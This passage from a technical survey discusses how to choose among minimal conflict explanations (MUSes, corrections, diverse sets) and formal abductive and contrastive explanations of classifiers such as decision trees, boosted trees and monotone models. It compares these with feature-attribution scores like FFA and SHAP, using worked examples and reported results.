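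Reducing 17 explanations to three helps, but a person could read all 17. The test does not show how the program would perform with millions of corrections, where selection matters most. The program may stop early if every constraint is in some MCS, but if even one constraint is in none, it must run the complete search.

### Explanations that differ as much as possible

Diversity methods choose explanations that differ widely from one another. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) applies this idea to Datalog, a rule language for databases. In that setting, an explanation is a set of database facts from which the rules derive a given answer. The distance between two explanations is the number of facts in only one of them, and the aim is to find k explanations whose pairwise distances have the largest sum.

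This problem is NP-hard even for a fixed query with a single rule. Calautti and colleagues found exact solutions practical only for k up to three. They give an approximate method that guarantees at least half of the maximum sum. Most of its runs took well under a second, and its results were usually close to the maximum.

For the car options, the two most different MUSes are {rack, convertible} and {budget, CD, leather}. They share no constraints, so their distance is five, and together they contain every constraint. They would make a good first screen. However, {budget, rack, leather} is also a MUS, so a customer who gives up the convertible and the CD player resolves both of the conflicts shown but still has an order that is 100 over budget.

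Adding up the distances can also reward near-duplicates. Suppose every explanation has ten members. Take two pairs of explanations, where the two in each pair share nine members but the pairs have no members in common. Their total distance is 4 × 20 + 2 × 2 = 84. Four explanations in which any two share four members have a total of only 6 × 12 = 72, although the reader would see four different arguments instead of two. Maximising the smallest distance between any two explanations would avoid this problem.

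*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) measures diversity differently. It defines two explanations of an observation as k-diverse if the distance between them is at least k, and it does not require them to be minimal. Irrelevant assumptions can then make two explanations look different when their essential parts are the same.

*On Diverse Solutions to Max-k-CSP and Bounded Degree k-SAT* (2026) considers assignments that satisfy nearly as many constraints as possible, and distinguishes diversity of the assignments from diversity of the constraints they satisfy. For example, two cars that differ only in colour are different assignments, but they satisfy the same constraints if none of the constraints concerns colour. Diversity of satisfied constraints is more useful to someone choosing which constraints to give up. Accepting solutions that satisfy slightly fewer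 constraints than the maximum also leaves more room for alternatives that differ in this way.

The table compares the rules on the car options. The preferred MUS assumes the ranking budget, leather, CD, rack, convertible.

| Rule | What the customer sees | Computation | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest MUS | {rack, convertible} | can need exponentially many rounds | the budget problem |
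| Preferred MUS | {budget, CD, leather} | about k log(n/k) checks | the rack and the convertible exclude each other |
| Cheapest MUS | {rack, convertible} if all costs are equal | as for the smallest MUS | conflicts with higher costs |
| Representative corrections | the three corrections above | can require a complete list | a convertible fits the budget |
| Most diverse pair of MUSes | {rack, convertible} and {budget, CD, leather} | NP-hard for database queries | the rack and leather exceed the budget |

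For an interactive system, QuickXplain is the easiest method to justify if the user can supply a ranking, because it quickly gives a predictable answer. A representative selection is better for a user who does not yet know what to give up, provided the system has time to find one.

### Is a smaller explanation easier to understand?

There is very little direct evidence from users. O'Sullivan and colleagues left user studies to future work. Gamba and colleagues measured cost and running time, and they describe how to measure understandability as an open question. Calautti and colleagues doubt that large numbers of nearly identical explanations are useful, but they support this with an argument, not an experiment.

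The case for small explanations rests partly on a review of the social sciences, cited by Lera-Leri and colleagues, which found that people typically select one or two reasons from many when they explain something. This supports showing few reasons, but it does not show that the smallest MUS contains the reasons a person would select. In the car example, a customer who cares mainly about the leather seats learns nothing about them from {rack, convertible}.

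Choosing explanations by size does have practical advantages. A smaller MUS gives the reader fewer statements to check, and anyone can compute its size without asking users for rankings or weights. In Fischetti's view, someone debugging an optimisation model wants to read a small conflict. If the members of a knowledge base are all about equally difficult, as the rows of an address table are, counting them is probably a reasonable guide to how difficult an explanation is.

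The main objection is that constraints are often not equally difficult. Under the difficulty scores used for logic grid puzzles, a proof from two clues scores 200 and a proof from three general rules scores 180, so the smaller proof counts as harder. Size also depends on the encoding. The hardware conflict has 39 clauses if the program counts them separately, but only two statements if it groups them. A MUS also lists premises but not the steps between them, so even a small MUS can require a long argument.

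A minimal explanation is sometimes harder to understand than a larger one. If a user requests 30 electrical extras and the wiring supports only 14, every MUS names 15 extras, so the system cannot choose between the MUSes by size. Stating that the wiring supports only 14 of the 30 extras is much clearer than showing any of the MUSes, although this explanation involves all 30 requests and so is not minimal.

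The way a conflict is presented may matter as much as its size. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) turn a MUS into a graph that shows how the constraints are related and what each one means, then have a language model write the explanation from it. They tested this on project schedules and university degree plans. Explanations written with the graph included more of the relevant reasons, had fewer errors and were more readable than those written without it. The test did not compare small conflicts with large ones, or one explanation with several, so it does not show how many explanations a system should present.

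## What changes when the thing explained is a trained classifier?

A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that assigns each input to a class. The input is a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. Someone who asks why a classifier refused a loan wants the reasons for a prediction. A prediction contains no contradiction, but adding its negation creates one, as it did for the logic puzzles and the ontologies.

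### A prediction as a conflict

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use two kinds of constraint:

- The hard constraints describe the classifier in logic and require its output to differ from the actual prediction.
- Each feature has a soft constraint, "this feature has its observed value".

Together these are inconsistent, because the observed values lead to the actual prediction. A MUS is a minimal set of feature values that forces the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is called an abductive explanation and explains why the classifier predicted this class. An MCS is a minimal set of features that, if allowed to change, can change the prediction. It is called a contrastive explanation because it explains why the classifier didn't predict another class.

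Ignatiev and colleagues used Reiter's theorem to show that the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind. With more than two classes, this holds only if every class other than the predicted one counts as a different outcome, so it does not cover the question "why not class B in particular?".

One of their examples is a decision tree, a classifier that asks one question after another until it reaches a prediction. This one predicts whether someone will read a text:

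- If the text is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
- If it is short and a follow-up, the person reads it if the author is known and skips it otherwise.

For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But {short, known author} is another, because a short text by a known author is read whether it is new or a follow-up. This second explanation is easy to miss because the tree does not check the author when the thread is new. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that would force the prediction, and it can include features that the classifier did not use on this input. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}.

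### A simple rule with the maximum number of explanations

Suppose a classifier has 2k+1 yes/no features and predicts the majority value. When every feature is yes, the problem has the same structure as 2k+1 electrical extras with wiring for k. It takes k+1 features to guarantee the prediction and k+1 changes to reverse it, so the abductive explanations are exactly the sets of k+1 features, and so are the contrastive explanations.

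With 21 features, there are 352,716 explanations of each kind, which is Sperner's upper bound for 21 constraints. A majority vote can therefore have as many minimal explanations as any model with the same number of features, even though few models are simpler. Researchers often recommend simple, transparent models because people can understand them, but that simplicity doesn't guarantee a short list of explanations.

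The number of explanations also depends on the input. In a majority vote over 21 features, it grows as the margin widens. If 11 features are yes and 10 are no, there is only one abductive explanation. If 12 are yes and nine are no, any 11 of the 12 force the prediction, so there are 12 abductive explanations and 66 contrastive ones.

### Decision trees

A program can find all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree's prediction in polynomial time. It records the features on which each path to a different class disagrees with the input, then keeps only the minimal sets. So there are never more contrastive explanations than paths. In the reading example, the two paths to "skip" give {length} and {thread, author}.

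Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that the abductive explanations can be exponentially more numerous. Suppose a tree tests a different feature at every node, and an input would get the same class from both halves of the tree, and from both halves of each half. An explanation can either fix the first feature and explain only the half that the input enters, or leave the first feature free and explain both halves. If each half has f explanations, the whole tree has f + f².

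A single question has one explanation, and the count rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 for two to six questions. A tree with 63 features and only six questions per input can therefore have more than three million abductive explanations, although it has 32 contrastive ones. A seventh question raises the number of abductive explanations above ten trillion.

Trees trained on real data behave similarly. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets and examined up to 100 inputs per tree. The table compares some of their results with those of Ignatiev and colleagues, who explained boosted tree models. These add up the scores of many small trees, here 50 per class.

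| Dataset | Abductive, single tree (median) | Abductive, single tree (maximum) | Contrastive, single tree (median) | Abductive, boosted trees (average) | Contrastive, boosted trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 16 | 444 | 13 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 54 | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| Spambase | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 50 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Handwritten 3 or 8 | 14,849,376 | 16,922,386,736,640 | 62 | – | – |
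| German credit | – | – | – | 59.2 | 66.8 |

Audemard and colleagues counted the trillions of explanations without listing them. They translated each prediction into a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one-to-one to the abductive explanations, then used a program that counts those assignments. This finished within 100 seconds on every input tested except some from three of the 90 datasets.

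By duality, the short list of contrastive explanations also shows which features are in every abductive explanation and which are in none. For the typical image of a 3 or an 8, eight pixels were in all the abductive explanations and about 94 in at least one.

### What counts as a feature

The larger models in the table have fewer explanations, and much of the difference probably comes from the encoding. The single trees treat every threshold as a separate yes/no feature, such as "older than 30" and "older than 40". The recidivism trees had about 148 of these features on average. The boosted trees treat each column of the data as one feature. The version of the recidivism data in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) has 15 columns. With 15 features, any classifier can have at most C(15, 7) = 6,435 abductive explanations for one prediction,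 fewer than the median for the single trees.

Grouping thresholds into columns therefore has the same effect as grouping clauses into statements did for the hardware designs. It also loses detail in the same way, since "age is 43" is a narrower reason than "age is over 40". Thresholds also need further hard constraints to connect them, because otherwise the encoding allows someone to be over 40 without being over 30.

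### Other classifiers

A monotone classifier never lowers its output when a feature increases. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) describes one that computes a student's grade from marks out of ten. The score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional research project if that is higher, and a score of 9 earns an A.

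Suppose a student has 10, 10 and 5 and did no project. We can test whether the quiz and exam marks guarantee the A by running the classifier twice, first with the other marks at their lowest possible values and then at their highest. Both runs give an A, so all values in between do too, and {quiz, exam} is an abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations are {quiz} and {exam}.

The deletion procedure runs the classifier twice per feature and needs no access to its internals. Listing explanations is harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether a monotone classifier with N features has more than N/2 abductive explanations is NP-complete. An output-polynomial algorithm for listing them would decide this in polynomial time, so none exists unless P = NP. But because the checks are fast, Fredman and Khachiyan's method can list both kinds of explanation together in quasi-polynomial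 time.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use a version of MARCO that makes one solver call for each explanation and one more at the end. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) reports the same number of calls for decision graphs, which are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin. On two datasets, complete lists for monotone classifiers averaged 2.35 and 9.09 explanations, counting both kinds. Running the classifiers took more than 99 per cent of the time.

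Listing every explanation was also practical for the boosted trees in the table. It took an average of under three seconds per prediction on five of the six datasets Ignatiev and colleagues tested, and about 17 seconds on the sixth, German credit.

Current work on neural networks mostly concerns finding a single explanation. *Slice and Explain* (2026) and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) free one feature at a time and use a solver to check whether the prediction could then change. Both speed up these checks with bounds on the values inside the network. *FAME* (2026) relies on the bounds themselves. If they show that the prediction cannot change, the remaining features are enough to force it, so the explanation is correct. But the explanation may not be minimal, because the bounds are wider than the true range and *FAME* can therefore keep an unnecessary feature.

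Counting explanations efficiently is an unsolved problem for much simpler models too. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which analyzes the complexity of explaining decision trees, rule lists and ensembles of them, identifies it as an open problem.

### Showing one explanation

The most common rule for choosing a single explanation is again to take a smallest one, and how hard that is depends on the model. A smallest abductive explanation is easy to find for a linear classifier, which adds up a contribution from each feature and compares the total with a threshold. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) gives a greedy method for linear classifiers that are also allowed to decline to answer. The method calculates how far each feature could lower the score if it were free to vary, then fixes features, starting with those that could lower it most, until the rest cannot bring the score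 below the threshold.

For example, suppose the score is 6 above the threshold and features a, b and c could lower it by 5, 3 and 3. If a is fixed, b and c can lower the score by at most 6, which is not enough to change the prediction, so {a} is a smallest explanation. The other abductive explanation is {b, c}.

For decision trees, finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard, while finding a smallest contrastive one takes polynomial time. For neural networks, the first problem is Σ2-hard and the second is NP-hard, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows that all the smallest contrastive explanations can be listed in output-polynomial time for a broad class of models that includes decision trees. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) applies the hitting-set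 method from the previous section, using contrastive examples to find smallest abductive explanations of networks.

The extra effort of finding a smallest abductive explanation may not gain much. On 11 of the 12 datasets that Audemard and colleagues report in detail, the smallest explanations had the same median size as those found by simple deletion. An input can also have many smallest explanations. One image of a 3 or an 8 had 3,072, and some images of a 4 or a 9 had more than 10,000.

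Small contrastive explanations can help find faults in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. In one image, many single pixels at the edge were each a contrastive explanation, meaning that changing any one of them could reverse the prediction. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to rely on those instead of the digit's shape.

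A loan applicant might want only explanations they can act on. Making "age has its observed value" a hard constraint removes every contrastive explanation that involves changing age and leaves the others unchanged.

### Scoring features across all explanations

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey propose summarising all the explanations instead of choosing among them. Their formal feature attribution (FFA) gives each feature the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Audemard and colleagues had defined the same score in 2021 under the name "explanatory importance". In the reading example, length scores 1, thread and author score 1/2 each, and the place of reading scores 0. In the unanimous vote of 21 features, each feature scores 11/21.

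Yu and colleagues illustrate FFA with boosted trees that predict whether someone earns less than $50,000. For one person, the abductive explanations are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. Education is in both, so it scores 1, and the other two features each score 1/2. LIME and SHAP, two popular programs that score features by testing many altered inputs, both gave some weight to the person's family relationship, which is in neither explanation. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) later applies FFA to simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols.

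Exact scores are hard to compute. Even deciding whether a score is above zero means deciding whether a feature is in some MUS. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, state that computing a score is #P-hard even for someone who already has all the contrastive explanations and each of them is a pair. Their proof miscounts some cases, but there is a simpler argument for the same result:

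1. Take any list of pairs of features, and let M be the unknown number of minimal hitting sets. Counting these is known to be #P-complete.
2. Add a new feature v, and pair it with every other feature.
3. A minimal hitting set of the longer list either consists of v and one of the M old hitting sets, or omits v and contains all the other features.
4. So v is in M of the M + 1 sets and scores M/(M + 1). Anyone who can compute this score can work out M.

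### Estimating the scores from a partial list

Yu and colleagues estimate FFA by running MARCO for a limited time and calculating each feature's share of the abductive explanations found so far. They set MARCO to look for contrastive explanations and collect the abductive ones as a by-product. This amounts to using maximal seeds, which tend to produce MUSes first. Each new abductive explanation contains none of the features in some set that hits all the earlier abductive explanations, so the early results are varied.

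The table gives the errors for boosted trees that classify images of 10 × 10 pixels. Each error is the difference between the estimated and exact scores, summed over all 100 pixels.

| Images | SHAP | FFA after 10 seconds | After 2 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 3 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 4.62 | 2.67 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| Chest X-rays | 17.90 | 5.37 | 3.39 | 1.64 |

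The average error per pixel was about 0.04 to 0.06 after ten seconds and about 0.01 to 0.03 after 20 minutes. That is encouraging, but the average may understate the error for the pixels that matter, since many pixels are in no explanation. The estimates also lack a guarantee like AMUSIC's, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether they converge quickly in general.

No exact scores were available for full-size images of 28 × 28 pixels, so the estimates after two hours served as the reference. The estimates after ten seconds differed from these by 8 to 12 in total. This shows that the scores settle down, but they could still be wrong, because explanations that MARCO reaches late would be missing from both lists.

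Looking for contrastive explanations gives better estimates at first but completes the list slowly. It requires many checks that prove a prediction cannot change, and these take longer than finding an example where it does. The method in the later paper by Yu and colleagues therefore switches to looking for abductive explanations once the recent contrastive ones are small or have stabilised in size. On 75 inputs, computing exact scores took an average of 19,312 seconds without the switch and 3,510 seconds with it. Looking for abductive explanations from the start took 3,255 seconds, but the early estimates were worse. Even the two faster approaches took nearly an hour per prediction for small images and short texts, which is far too slow for routine use.

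### Is the share of explanations the right measure?

The "error" of SHAP in the table assumes that FFA is the correct measure of importance, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. SHAP instead measures how the average output changes as features become known. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP scores can mislead. In one of their examples, the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it is 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, fixing x1 determines the output, so x2 is irrelevant. But learning that x1 = 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if x2 is unknown, and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if x2 is known. These two effects cancel, so x1 scores 0, while x2 scores 1/4.

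This is a good reason not to read a SHAP score of zero as "irrelevant", but it does not show that FFA ranks the relevant features well. One criticism is that FFA ignores the size of explanations, even though a feature in many short explanations seems more important than a feature in many long ones. Yu and colleagues divided each explanation's contribution by its size, and the results hardly changed.

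A more serious problem is that the score counts each variant of an explanation separately. Suppose one explanation is {a, b}, and the other 1,024 each contain c and one feature from each of ten pairs. Then c scores 1,024/1,025, while a and b score 1/1,025 each, even though their explanation needs only two features and the others need 11. Dividing by size does not help, because c's total would still be 1,024/11, or about 93, compared with 1/2 each for a and b.

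Létoffé and colleagues describe another score that avoids this. Their method fixes the features one at a time until they force the prediction, and repeats this for many random orders. A feature's score is the fraction of orders in which it is the last one fixed. In the example above, a and b score about 0.31 each and c about 0.08. As with FFA, a feature scores zero exactly when it is in no abductive explanation.

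Estimating this score requires only a way to check whether a set of features forces the prediction, not a list of explanations. That check is slow for neural networks, so Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. A set passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per image, compared with 281 for SHAP. The two programs' top five features had essentially no overlap on the digits, but overlapped considerably on some small datasets.

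A general objection to abductive explanations is that they must hold even for combinations of values that never occur, which makes them longer than a person would need. One reply is to check them against a sample, and another is to add what is known about the features as hard constraints. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies the second approach. For example, if follow-ups always come from known authors, "short" alone explains why someone reads the text, and the two abductive explanations become one.

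Neither reply guarantees a short list of important features. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) points out that the features with a non-zero FFA usually far outnumber those in a single explanation. For the images of a 3 or an 8, the medians were about 94 features with a non-zero FFA and 19 in a single explanation. Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If few sampled inputs share the fixed values, a set can pass the check even though an unsampled input with those values gets a different prediction. In the earlier tests of monotone classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues found this kind of failure in Anchor, a program that uses sampling to judge whether a set of features is enough. On one dataset, 64 per cent of its explanations did not hold for every possible input.
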